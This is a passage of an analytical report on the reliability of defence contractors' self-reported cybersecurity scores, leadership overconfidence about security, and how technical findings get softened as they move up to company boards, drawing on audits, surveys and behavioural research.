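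In another case, the responsible DoD official disagreed with the auditors and said the contractor met the requirements for encryption and removable media. The contractor relied on the physical security of its premises, which the auditors thought would not stop a dishonest employee. A contractor that shared the official's view would sincerely give itself a higher score than the auditors would.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covers five audits, including these two, of 29 contractors in total. In four, auditors found contractors that did not enforce the extra login check or strong passwords. In all five, they concluded that DoD contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors complied with the requirements the auditors had selected, so the officials were relying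 on the companies' word.

The inspector general's staff also helped investigate five contractors suspected of fraud and found that all five had failed to fix known flaws in time. Because these companies were already under suspicion, they are even less representative of contractors in general.

None of this work measures how inflated self-scores are. The auditors tested selected controls, not all 110 requirements, and did not compare their results with the scores that companies had filed. The 2018 and 2019 audits could not have made that comparison, because the DoD did not release the first version of its scoring method until November 2019, according to a presentation by DIBCAC (2020), the department's assessment centre for contractors.

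The DoD should be able to compare contractors' own scores with the government's using its own records. Under a contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the summary scores from all assessments go into SPRS, whether the contractor or the government carried them out. For each company with both scores, an analyst could subtract one from the other to find the usual difference. The result would still be biased if government assessors tend to visit companies they already doubt, or those with the most sensitive work.

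### Scores rise while confidence falls

CyberSheath, which sells security and compliance services to contractors, commissions the longest-running survey of their self-scores. Merrill Research, which conducts the survey, questioned 302 contractors in May 2026. The table combines figures from CyberSheath's *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026) with an earlier average from the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

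| Year | Average self-score | Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The 24-point fall in the last year is too large to be chance. If the 2025 survey was about the same size and both samples were random, the margin of error would be about six points. But respondents reported both their scores and their confidence, and the survey did not check the scores against an outside assessment.

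The confidence question is about the accuracy of the score, so a company with a poor score can be right to feel confident. A contractor that is certain of its reported score of −12 does not necessarily think its defences are good. If the true score is −90 or +20, the contractor was overprecise, meaning too sure that its figure was accurate.

Mandatory outside assessments, which were six months away in May 2026, may explain why contractors' confidence fell while their scores rose. A company preparing for an assessment might fix some weaknesses, which would raise its score, but also discover how little evidence it had for other claims, which would lower its confidence. However, contractors had known since at least 2024 that assessments were coming, and 89 per cent were still highly confident in 2025.

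Fraud cases may also have made contractors more cautious. The MORSECORP settlement showed in 2025 that a false score could cost millions, but LOGZONE's settlement came too late to influence the 2026 answers. Fear of prosecution should lead companies to lower inflated scores, yet the average rose, so real improvements would have had to outweigh any such corrections.

Alternatively, the survey may have reached better-prepared companies in 2025. The average score rose by 45 points from 2024, and if the companies were the same, they would have had to fix an average of at least nine requirements each in a year. The figures for the 2026 sample are also odd. Cybersecurity Dive says that every company in it had annual revenue between $500,000 and $1 million, but CyberSheath puts the average compliance budget at $155,204. Companies that small would be spending at least 15 per cent of their revenue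 on compliance, so either they are very unusual or one of the figures is wrong.

Nobody has established which of these explanations is right, and several could be true together. A survey that returned to the same contractors each year and asked whether an outsider had reviewed their score since the previous survey could help distinguish between the explanations.

It is also unclear whether the fall in confidence is bad news. Contractors may now be judging their scores more realistically if many were inflated in 2024, but they may be too doubtful if the scores have become more accurate since then.

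One result in the survey depends on an outside check. Of the contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment, 63 per cent said they passed on the first attempt. More than a third therefore failed at first, although companies seldom pay for an assessment they expect to fail. According to MeriTalk, another trade publication, 97 per cent of those assessed had used an outside firm to help them prepare. Contractors that have not yet sought an assessment may be less ready and might fail more often. The median contractor in the survey thought it was only 70 per cent ready.

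### Confidence without a current score

For *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026), Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive files, surveyed 273 people from 17 to 31 July 2026, all at companies that do business with the DoD. Of these, 96 per cent were confident that their self-reported score would survive a review. Only 60 per cent of that confident group said they had a current score on file, and 29 per cent said they had both a current score and a platform authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

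The 60 per cent figure is more informative. It means that roughly 105 people were confident that their score would hold up but did not say that they had submitted a current one. The 29 per cent figure is less informative because contractors need a cloud provider that meets FedRAMP's standard or an equivalent only if they store sensitive information with one, rather than keeping it all on their own servers. Kiteworks sells a FedRAMP-authorised platform, so it benefits when contractors treat the lack of one as a gap.

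Most of the difference between Kiteworks' 96 per cent and the 65 per cent in CyberSheath's survey comes from the wording. Kiteworks included people who were "somewhat" confident. Only about half of its respondents were "very confident", which is lower than CyberSheath's figure for those who were extremely or very confident.

Kiteworks emphasises 30 respondents whose self-assessment showed partial compliance, or who were in the early stages or had not started. Because 80 per cent of them were confident in their score, Kiteworks concludes that their confidence is detached from their actual compliance. That is a fair criticism of a company that has not assessed itself, but a company that is half compliant and has reported a correspondingly low score has good reason to think a reviewer would agree with the score.

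The survey also tested respondents' knowledge by asking which of four obligations remained in force after the DoD suspended outside assessments that month. The correct answer was all four. Respondents who were "very confident" that they understood the change got 2.48 right on average, the same as those who were "somewhat confident". The "not very confident" averaged 1.43 and the "not at all confident" 0.67. The less confident groups therefore did know less on average, but being very confident was no better a sign of knowledge than being somewhat confident. Kiteworks labels the question "select up to three", so some respondents may have stopped at three if they saw that instruction, although 17 per cent got all four right.

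Unlike most of the other surveys, this test compares confidence and knowledge in the same people. However, it measures whether they had followed the news, not whether their systems were secure. The sample is also unusual. Sixty-four per cent of respondents said their company needed the highest level of certification, which the DoD reserves for its most critical unclassified information, and 38 per cent were in Europe. Only 5 per cent worked for companies with 50 to 249 employees, while small businesses make up about three-quarters of American defence suppliers.

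### The plan to check the scores, and its suspension

The DoD had intended to stop relying on self-scores for much of this work. After the inspector general's 2019 audit, it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to verify that contractors meet requirements that already bind them. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes three levels:

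- Level 1 covers basic contract information. Companies check themselves against 15 requirements every year.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and all 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need an accredited outside assessor every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government assessors do the checking.

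Companies must also affirm every year that they still comply. Self-assessments under the programme began in November 2025. Outside assessments for Level 2 were due to become mandatory on 10 November 2026, but the DoD suspended them on 13 July 2026. The order also halted the later phases, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

Officials justified the decision mainly by the cost of the requirements to small businesses. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, Kirsten Davies, the DoD's chief information officer, said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized companies more than $7 billion a year. She also said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments, but only about 100 assessors were approved to do them. On those figures, each assessor would have to complete about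 330 assessments a year, more than one every working day. GAO had warned in March that the DoD had not documented how it would cope if there were too few assessors.

The shortage is hard to dispute, but the cost argument is weaker. MeriTalk reports that the DoD cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, removing the outside assessor would save about a third of the cost. The DoD's own earlier estimates for an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. The newer figures are so much higher that they probably include work on the companies' defences, most of which the government already required of contractors.

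In September, Davies also said that compliance is not the same as security. This is true for the reasons given earlier, and it is a reason to test defences more directly, but it does not make a company's unchecked score more reliable.

Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the DoD, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. CyberSheath's chief executive also wants verification to remain central, although his company makes money by preparing contractors for it. According to Davies, more than half of the respondents to the department's review favoured a pause and some reform, though many of them would presumably have had to pay for the assessments.

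The DoD firmed up the suspension on 3 September, when it told contracting officers in a memo to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts and open invitations to bid. By late October the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension remained in force. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and report their scores, and the government can assess selected companies and the Justice Department can sue those that lie.

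For now, most contractors score their own compliance, and the assessments that would have shown the accuracy of those scores are on hold. The DoD could measure it much more cheaply by having government assessors recheck a random sample of contractors. A sample of 200 would let it estimate the share whose self-scores were more than 20 points too high, with a margin of error of at most seven percentage points. Even at the top of the department's own cost range, 200 assessments would cost about $24 million.

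## Why do leaders stay confident when nothing seems to go wrong?

A year without a known breach is only weak evidence that the defences work, but leaders often stay confident because it feels like proof. Executives also tend to be too sure of their own judgement, and investors and employers often reward people who sound sure. All this can mislead a leader even if staff report everything they know.

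### Executives as forecasters

The best evidence on how executives judge uncertainty comes from finance. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 40 quarterly surveys of senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, from June 2001 to March 2011. Respondents forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If they had judged the uncertainty well, the return would have landed between the two figures 80 per cent of the time. It did so only 36.3 per cent of the time overall, and 59 per cent in the calmest quarters.

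The researchers collected more than 13,300 forecasts, but everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the surveys cover only about ten separate years of market history, including the 2008 crash. The width of the CFOs' ranges is better evidence because it does not depend on what happened in that decade. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80 per cent of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns followed a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, they would have contained the return about 34 per cent of the time. This is close to the actual figure, which suggests that the main error was overprecision rather than excessive optimism about the market.

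Only 5 to 8 per cent of invited executives usually answered each survey, and they may not be typical. However, Ben-David and colleagues cite a separate study, based on 50 years of survey data, in which Japanese chief executives were similarly miscalibrated.

A stock-market forecast is different from a judgement about one's own servers, but the CFOs' ranges were also far too narrow for the returns on their own companies' projects, which they might be expected to know better. Those who were miscalibrated about the market were miscalibrated about their projects too. The CFOs also had better feedback than most security executives, since they could compare each forecast with the result a year later. It would be surprising if CISOs, who may wait years to learn whether they were right, were much better calibrated. This gives reason to expect security leaders to be too sure of their estimates, such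 as how long a recovery would take, but not to expect them to overrate their defences.

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred chief executives' overconfidence from their personal investments. A chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so it is prudent to sell some of its shares and invest the money elsewhere. One who keeps a large holding anyway may be too optimistic about the company. Executives' decisions about their own money are harder to fake than survey answers, but some may keep the shares to reassure investors or because they have good reason to expect the price to rise.

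Overconfidence also seems to affect what companies tell the public. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues studied securities class actions, in which shareholders sue a company for making falsely positive statements or leaving out bad news. Companies with overconfident chief executives were about 25 per cent more likely to face such a lawsuit, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. The lawsuits concerned company statements in general, not security in particular.

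There seems to be no comparable study of whether companies with overconfident executives suffer more breaches. Such a study would be hard to do, because a complacent company might also notice fewer of its breaches.

### How much a quiet year proves

A leader can learn little from a year without a breach, as a simple calculation with illustrative figures shows. Suppose a new chief executive thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company's defences are strong and a 50 per cent chance that they are weak. The yearly chance of a breach is 5 per cent if they are strong and 20 per cent if they are weak. Assume for now that the company notices every breach.

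A year passes without one. Strong defences would produce a quiet year 95 per cent of the time and weak defences 80 per cent of the time, so the chance that the defences are strong is now:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

The chief executive has learned very little, because a quiet year was the likely result either way. After five quiet years in a row, the chance is:

0.95⁵ ÷ (0.95⁵ + 0.80⁵) = 70%

If the company started with a 50 per cent chance that its defences were strong, it would need thirteen years without a breach to raise that chance to 90 per cent, and by then it would probably have replaced most of the systems in question. A breach in the first year would cut the chance to 20 per cent. The company would learn much more from a test that weak defences usually fail than from a year of waiting.

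However, companies do not notice every breach. If half go unnoticed, the yearly chance of a known breach falls to 2.5 per cent with strong defences and 10 per cent with weak ones. One year without a known breach raises the chance that the defences are strong from 50 to only 52 per cent, and five such years raise it to 60 per cent.

Breaches can also take a long time to discover. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) cites a figure from IBM, which sells security services, that companies take 181 days on average to discover a data breach. If attackers entered a company's systems in August and went unnoticed for that long, its directors would still think in December that the year had been quiet. The average leaves out breaches that nobody ever discovers.

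A quiet year may even be worthless as evidence of security if companies with weak defences are also worse at noticing intruders. A company that switched off all its monitoring would have the cleanest record, however many breaches it suffered. Suppose a company with strong defences has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year and notices four out of five breaches, while one with weak defences has a 20 per cent chance and notices one out of five. Each has a 4 per cent chance of a known breach in any year, so the chief executive could not tell from any number of quiet years which kind of company it is.

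Leaders are right to take some comfort from a quiet year, but they can take too much, and experience may only partly correct this. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) compared experienced professionals with an inexperienced control group in a simulation game about building a company's security. New capabilities took time to develop, and players could not predict when attacks would come. Over 1,479 runs, the professionals understood the delays no better than the novices, though they were better at learning to act before an attack. Players could learn by replaying the game, but a real CISO cannot replay a year to see what a different budget would have done.

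### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People often find near misses reassuring when they should find them worrying. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate near misses.

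In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do. According to the paper's online supplement, all participants in one experiment saw data about past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information chose riskier options than those without it.

They did so because they felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. If security leaders react in the same way, a company's written risk assessment might not show the change. After a near miss, a CISO could leave the estimated chance of a serious breach at 20 per cent and still postpone the repair, because 20 per cent no longer feels alarming.

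A near miss is a reason to feel safer if a control stopped the attack, since that is evidence that the control works, but a reason to worry more if only luck prevented harm. Suppose that attackers get into 5 per cent of strongly defended companies and 20 per cent of weakly defended ones each year, and that half of these intrusions do no harm by chance. A harmless intrusion is then four times as likely at a weakly defended company. A leader who had put the chance that the company's defences were strong at 50 per cent should lower it to 20 per cent after a harmless intrusion, the same as after a damaging one.

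Leaders may not know whether skill or luck saved them from an attack. Van Steen and colleagues distinguish between near misses in which a person or system acted to stop the attack and those in which no harm occurred because someone or something did not act. An example of the first kind is the 2016 attempt to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh Bank. A Deutsche Bank employee noticed that a payment instruction said "fandation" instead of "foundation" and asked about it, which prevented further losses of roughly $850 million to $870 million. In the second kind, an employee may believe a fraudulent email but forget to answer it, or an attack may fail because it was built for the latest version of a program and the company had not yet installed the update. A chief executive who hears only that the attack failed could mistake slow updating for good security.

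The wording of a near-miss report can influence how people react. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, with participants of varying expertise. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect. However, according to *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, people who hear the more alarming version are only about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss at all. The alarming version may therefore prevent false comfort without making anyone more careful than before.

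Near misses may not have the same effect in cybersecurity. In one of the two experiments in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, participants with a near-miss experience were more likely to choose the safer response when the options described what they could gain. The effect seems to depend on how the options are described, so the NASA results are a reason to check how executives react to near misses rather than assume they always relax.

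*Persistent Cybersecurity Overconfidence* (Smith, Ganye and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment that would test this more directly. The paper, presented at the information-systems conference AMCIS 2026, includes expected findings but no results. In the design, participants play a company's decision-makers for 12 rounds. In each round they estimate the company's resilience, divide a fixed budget among competing priorities and decide whether to escalate their response to a threat. The researchers then subtract the company's actual resilience from the participants' estimate.

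Smith and colleagues can do this because they control the conditions at the invented company, which was not possible in the surveys of real executives. They expect overconfident participants to invest too little and escalate too late, especially when feedback is ambiguous. They also expect near misses to make participants more overconfident. Even if they are right, the result would show only how people behave over 12 rounds of a game. Real executives may wait years between incidents, but they also have more to lose and colleagues who can challenge them.

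### Effort as a substitute for results

Leaders who cannot observe security directly can still see how much the company spends on it and how many employees have completed their training, and they can easily mistake these for safety. If a company with weak defences buys a useless security product in January, it still has an 80 per cent chance, based on the figures above, of reaching December without a breach. If it does, its executives may credit the product.

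Phishing training, for example, may achieve little. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that training reduced phishing rates by just 1.7 per cent in an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. One reason is that most people did not engage with the training materials shown after they fell for a simulated attack, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don’t prevent employees from falling for phishing scams*. A company could therefore truthfully tell its directors that everyone had received training, even though the training had barely changed how many people an attacker could fool.

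The training trial covered only one organisation, and the researchers drew their conclusion about training "as commonly deployed today", so better training might work. Some security spending is necessary, because backups and network monitoring cost money. But a company may also have a large budget because it was recently breached, faces unusually dangerous attackers or runs expensive old systems. Executives who approved the budget have a further reason to think it worked, because otherwise they wasted the money.

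### Who rewards confidence

Investors give executives a reason to present an incident as minor. Schuetz, Chen and colleagues, in *Does ransomware make investors “WannaCry”?* (2025), studied share prices after public companies disclosed ransomware attacks. Relative to what the wider market would predict, shares fell 4.40 per cent when an attack disrupted operations but rose 2.87 per cent when the company narrowly avoided disruption. For a $10 billion company, that would be a loss of $440 million or a gain of $287 million.

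Schuetz and colleagues attribute the share price gains to bias, because the attack is still bad news about the company's exposure. But some of the reaction may be sensible, if investors had feared worse or learned from the disclosure that the company can contain an attack. Either way, executives see the share price rise after a lucky escape, which makes it harder for anyone in the company to argue that the escape was a warning.

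Share prices may react less predictably than these figures suggest. *The Effect of Ransomware Disclosure on Stock Prices* (Biedova, 2025) found that they did not always fall after companies disclosed ransomware attacks. The reaction seemed to depend on factors such as the severity of the attack, media coverage and whether the company disclosed the attack voluntarily. Executives may still fear a fall, even though it often does not happen, and that fear is enough to make them offer reassurance.

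Customers probably create a similar incentive. They can seldom inspect a supplier's defences, so a supplier that admits its doubts may lose a contract to one that has the same weaknesses but does not mention them. Some executives in the study by Flostrand and colleagues said that leaders feel they must project confidence to the board. A leader who gives the same reassurance every quarter may come to believe it.

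Promotion may also favour the overconfident. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by the economists Goel and Thakor that overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious ones stay in the middle. The same could happen in security. Based on the quiet-year figures, about 33 of 100 executives who save money by running weak defences would get through five years without a breach. They would have lower costs than their careful colleagues and the same clean record, so a company that promoted on results might choose them first.

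The job market also appears to reward overconfidence. Ding (2023) found that overconfident chief executives who left a company were more likely to be hired to lead another, and spent less time looking. Employers may have good reason to hire them, because these executives were also more likely to improve their new company's performance.

Legal risk can make overconfident leaders more cautious. Banerjee and colleagues found that overconfident chief executives seemed to moderate their behaviour after a securities class action, and that companies that had faced one were less likely to hire an overconfident chief executive. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that tightened corporate oversight, also reduced the extra risk of lawsuits that came with overconfident chief executives. Better governance can therefore restrain these executives before shareholders sue, though the study does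 not show whether it makes them judge security more accurately.

### When confidence helps

Leaders cannot always wait for certainty. A chief executive told that intruders may be in the network might have to decide whether to stop a factory before anyone can confirm the intrusion. She also has to persuade staff and lenders to support plans that may fail. If she voiced every doubt, she might never get a difficult security programme started.

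Research on companies supports part of this defence. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘My way’?* (2022) describes a study of 106 chief executives of American manufacturing companies, in which those with a positive but realistic view of themselves adjusted their risks to market conditions. Christian Resick, the lead researcher, says that confidence becomes dangerous when chief executives start to disregard feedback. But the researchers judged personality largely from speeches, interviews and letters to shareholders, so they may have measured how confident the executives wanted to appear.

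Resick's warning sign is also less useful in security. A leader can listen carefully to all the feedback she gets and still be overconfident, because most of that feedback is just an absence of incidents.

A leader's overconfidence can even benefit a company if knowledgeable people supervise that leader. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, found the strongest link between overconfident chief executives and breakthrough innovations at companies whose boards had both expertise and power. Those companies had 128 per cent more breakthroughs, relative to the sample average. Overconfident chief executives achieved fewer breakthroughs under powerful boards without expertise than under boards with little expertise or power. A board that wants a bold chief executive therefore needs directors who understand the subject, but many directors struggle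 even with the language of security reports.

Leaders also benefit more from boldness in innovation than in security. One breakthrough can pay for many failed projects, and leaders soon learn from customers which products have failed. In security, the best result is that nothing happens, and an overconfident leader can miss a cheap chance to prevent a loss.

Suppose a breach would cost the company $10 million, and a $400,000 programme would make weak defences strong for a year. On the illustrative figures above, the programme would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 20 to 5 per cent if the defences are weak, which is worth $1.5 million, and achieve nothing if they are already strong. After one quiet year, a calibrated leader puts the chance that they are weak at 46 per cent. The programme is then worth about $690,000, so she should approve it. A leader who concludes from the same quiet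 year that the defences are 90 per cent likely to be strong values the programme at $150,000 and turns it down.

Leaders can act decisively without this kind of certainty. A chief executive can order her staff to make sure the company can restore its payroll system within 24 hours, and also tell the board that she sees only a 60 per cent chance of doing so with the current backups.

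## What happens to a technical finding on its way to the board?

Executives can misread an uneventful year even if their staff tell them everything, and staff often hold something back. A serious finding usually passes through several people before it reaches the directors, and each of them has reasons to shorten or soften it. They have to leave out most findings, because a large company can have thousands and a board may spend only half an hour a quarter on security. Their summary misleads the directors when it omits a fact that would have changed the directors' decision.

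### From the tester to the boardroom

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone lying. A company hires a tester, who finds 40 old accounts that still need only a password to log in. One belonged to a database administrator who has left. The tester guesses its password and reaches the company's backup servers. She writes that a criminal could delete the backups before locking the payroll system, and that she had no time to find out where the other 39 accounts lead.

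An IT manager turns her four pages into a ticket, an entry in the department's work-tracking system that reads "Turn on login codes for 40 old accounts." The ticket gives the engineer what he needs, a task he can finish, but it omits the backups and the 39 accounts that nobody has explored. A team whose managers count closed tickets has good reason to prefer this version to an open-ended investigation.

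The tester rated the finding critical, which under the company's rules means a repair within a week. Some of the accounts run overnight jobs, which the operations manager would have to interrupt at the end of the month. He argues that an attacker would first have to guess a password, and he and the tester settle on "medium", which allows ninety days. He may be right about the odds, but a higher rating would also have disrupted his work that week. Anyone who reads the rating later won't see that they disagreed.

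The finding then enters the risk register, a list of the organisation's main risks, each with an owner who decides whether to reduce or accept it. The risk team groups the accounts and eleven similar weaknesses under "weak login checks on older systems" and scores the likelihood as "possible". The owner, the head of IT, accepts the risk until a replacement system arrives in the spring. The entry leaves out the names of the tester and an engineer who wrote that spring was too late. This suits the head of IT, who would find it harder to accept a risk over a colleague's written objection. The entry also leaves out the tester's doubts, because the form has no space for what nobody has checked.

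The CISO must summarise sixty such entries in two pages for the executive committee. She reports that the programme to strengthen login checks is 85 per cent complete, which is true and reflects well on her. The committee postponed the replacement system last year to save money, and its members ask her to drop the risks that are "already being managed". The directors see an amber circle and an upward arrow beside "access controls". Everyone involved could defend what they wrote, but the directors do not know that an outsider has reached the backups, and they may still believe that the company could restore its payroll system within a day.

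### What CISOs say about reporting to boards

Real CISOs describe translating findings in a similar way. For *Cyber security is a dark art*, Da Silva and Jensen (2022) interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders, mostly at multinational companies based in the United Kingdom. One CISO kept his language "as monosyllabic as we can". Another explained ransomware to his board without the technical detail. He described how vulnerable the company was, what an attack might cost and what it would cost to reduce the risk, which gave the directors what they needed to make a decision.

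Boards also miss information for less defensible reasons. Several CISOs said their superiors pressed them to measure risks that the CISOs thought were impossible to measure. A CISO who gives in and supplies a single number hides their uncertainty. Another participant said of a member of his team that "you might not put him in front of the board", so the person who understands a problem best may never explain it to directors.

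Directors would struggle to notice such omissions. One CISO, explaining why he tries to be honest, said "it's very easy to mislead" a board because its members do not know enough. A non-executive director accepted that the board would never have deep expertise and thought it had to learn which questions to ask.

The interviewer was a practising CISO who found participants largely through professional contacts, so they may have been more candid than other CISOs would be, and they may not be typical. Da Silva and Jensen also did not compare any board report with the findings behind it. Their interviews therefore show that CISOs have the opportunity and some motives to soften bad news, but not how often they do.

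In a study by Flostrand and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, one executive said "You need to project confidence" and added "even if you are more removed from the reality of the situation". Executives felt most pressure to reassure the board when contracts, partnerships or investment were at stake. According to the article, employees assume that the IT department keeps the systems secure, IT staff assume that their manager does, and the manager relies on directors and top executives. An engineer who thinks that someone senior is already handling a problem has little reason to raise it again.

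### How small losses add up

A board can miss most serious findings even if nobody hides much. As an illustration, suppose that a finding has to pass through an IT manager, a risk team, a CISO and an executive committee, and that each passes on intact four out of five of the serious findings it receives. The chance that a finding reaches the board intact is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

An auditor who examined any one of the four layers might think it fairly reliable, yet the board would miss or misread 59 per cent of serious findings. For nine out of ten to reach the board, each layer would have to pass on more than 97 per cent. With only two layers at the original rate of 80 per cent, 64 per cent would arrive.

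If staff had ten serious findings, the directors would hear a full account of about four and might reasonably conclude that there were four. Silence would also tell them little. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the company has a particular serious weakness, and that staff would certainly have found it. If the directors hear nothing, the chance falls only to 37 per cent:

0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 1) = 37%

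The figure of four in five is invented, and the layers may not filter independently. If all four would drop the same findings, such as those about systems due for replacement, the first would remove them all and 80 per cent of findings would reach the board. But the missing fifth would all be of one kind, so in this example the board would know nothing about the company's oldest systems.

People can pass on a wrong picture because they are mistaken or because they slant it. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) presents a mathematical model of a project manager who may misjudge how a project is going and may also report it as better than he believes. Error and slant together can produce very large differences between a project's true and reported status, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the slant. One would expect this in a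 chain of reports, since honest mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, while small slants in the same direction add up.

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) also considers reports that are too pessimistic. A manager might describe a project as worse than it is to get more time, just as a CISO might exaggerate a weakness to get more money. A board that assumes all its reports are too optimistic could overcorrect.

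Anandasivam and Premm present a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on new computer systems in government agencies. The respondents were more likely to slant their status reports if the project was large, important or short of controls. If security reports follow the same pattern, directors get the least reliable information about the systems that matter most. However, the study covered reports on project progress rather than security, and some respondents may not have admitted slanting theirs.

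### Why people keep quiet

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, traces the term to Rosen and Tesser, who found in a 1970 laboratory experiment that people were more reluctant to share bad news than good news. People may keep quiet to protect themselves, spare the listener or follow social norms. Even information systems auditors, whose job is to find problems, are often reluctant to report them, according to an earlier study that Park cites.

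Researchers who study the mum effect in technology usually divide the decision to speak up into three steps. An employee who knows of a problem decides whether someone ought to report it, then whether that is her own responsibility, and finally whether she is willing to do it. Most of the experiments are role-plays that do not concern security. Participants read about a troubled software project and say how likely they would be to report its problems.

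In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage participants' silence would cause and how much wrongdoing they had seen. According to Park, their model accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in willingness to report. Park also describes a 2004 experiment by Keil and colleagues on organisational climate and information asymmetry, where the employee knows things about the project that the boss does not. That model accounted for 38 per cent of the variation, and climate affected willingness by changing how responsible participants felt for reporting. Information asymmetry is probably greater in security than in most software projects, because an executive may never notice an unprotected account, whereas a customer will eventually notice that a product is unfinished.

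Some of these results may be fragile. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. As before, participants who thought that someone ought to report the news felt more responsible for reporting it, though only to people inside the organisation. But wrongdoing no longer had a significant effect on how responsible they felt. In the original experiment, people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, but in the replication they were more reluctant. Conscientious employees may therefore not be the ones who tell their managers, though no single role-play experiment can settle this.

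Park, Im and Keil (2008) studied blame and time pressure in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*. In the experiment, which Park's dissertation describes in detail, 159 students each played a member of a software team that had promised a product to an important customer. They learned that one of the product's two main parts had a serious fault. In some versions an outside supplier had built the faulty part, and in others the student was responsible for it. Delivery was either one month or twelve months away.

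Participants were more willing to tell the boss about the fault if they could blame the supplier. A close deadline also made them more willing, but only indirectly, by strengthening their belief that someone ought to report the fault and that they were responsible for doing so. In his dissertation, Park describes the responsibility scale as running from low to high, yet finds that higher scores went with more willingness to report, which contradicts his conclusion. The published paper reaches the same conclusion as the dissertation, so he may have reversed the scale before the analysis.

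If security staff behave in the same way, an engineer will report a flaw in a supplier's product more readily than one in a server he set up badly himself. Security weaknesses also rarely have a deadline. An old account that has needed only a password for six years will probably go another month without incident, so nobody feels pressed to report it today.

In *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009), Park and Keil examined how organisations discourage people from speaking up. Participants read one of eight versions of a story about a software bug. The manager in the story either welcomed bad news or rejected it. The company either gave staff formal ways to send criticism upwards or had none and made decisions centrally. Its top managers either resembled the participant in ethnicity, age and gender or did not. All three factors contributed to a climate of silence,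 the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

In Park's dissertation, which describes this experiment with 250 students, the manager's reaction to bad news had the strongest effect on that climate, about two and a half times the effect of demographic difference and three and a half times that of the company's structure and policies. A company could therefore have a formal reporting procedure that staff do not use because their manager punishes bad news.

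The climate of silence strongly reduced participants' willingness to report the bug, but accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in whether they thought someone should report it. People who expected to suffer for speaking up mostly did not convince themselves that the bug was unimportant. In a real company, a whole team might agree that a weakness is serious and still say nothing. The link between climate and willingness may look stronger than it is, because the same people answered both sets of questions, and someone who says that reporting the bug could harm her career has almost said that she would not report it. The effect of the manager's reaction is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the versions.

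Employees may also stay silent because they think a colleague will speak. Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school, describes research by Hussain, Shu and colleagues in which employees were less willing to raise an issue when several of them knew about it. The research included experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. A flaw described in a ticket that fifty engineers can read may therefore be less likely to reach an executive than one that only a single engineer knows about.

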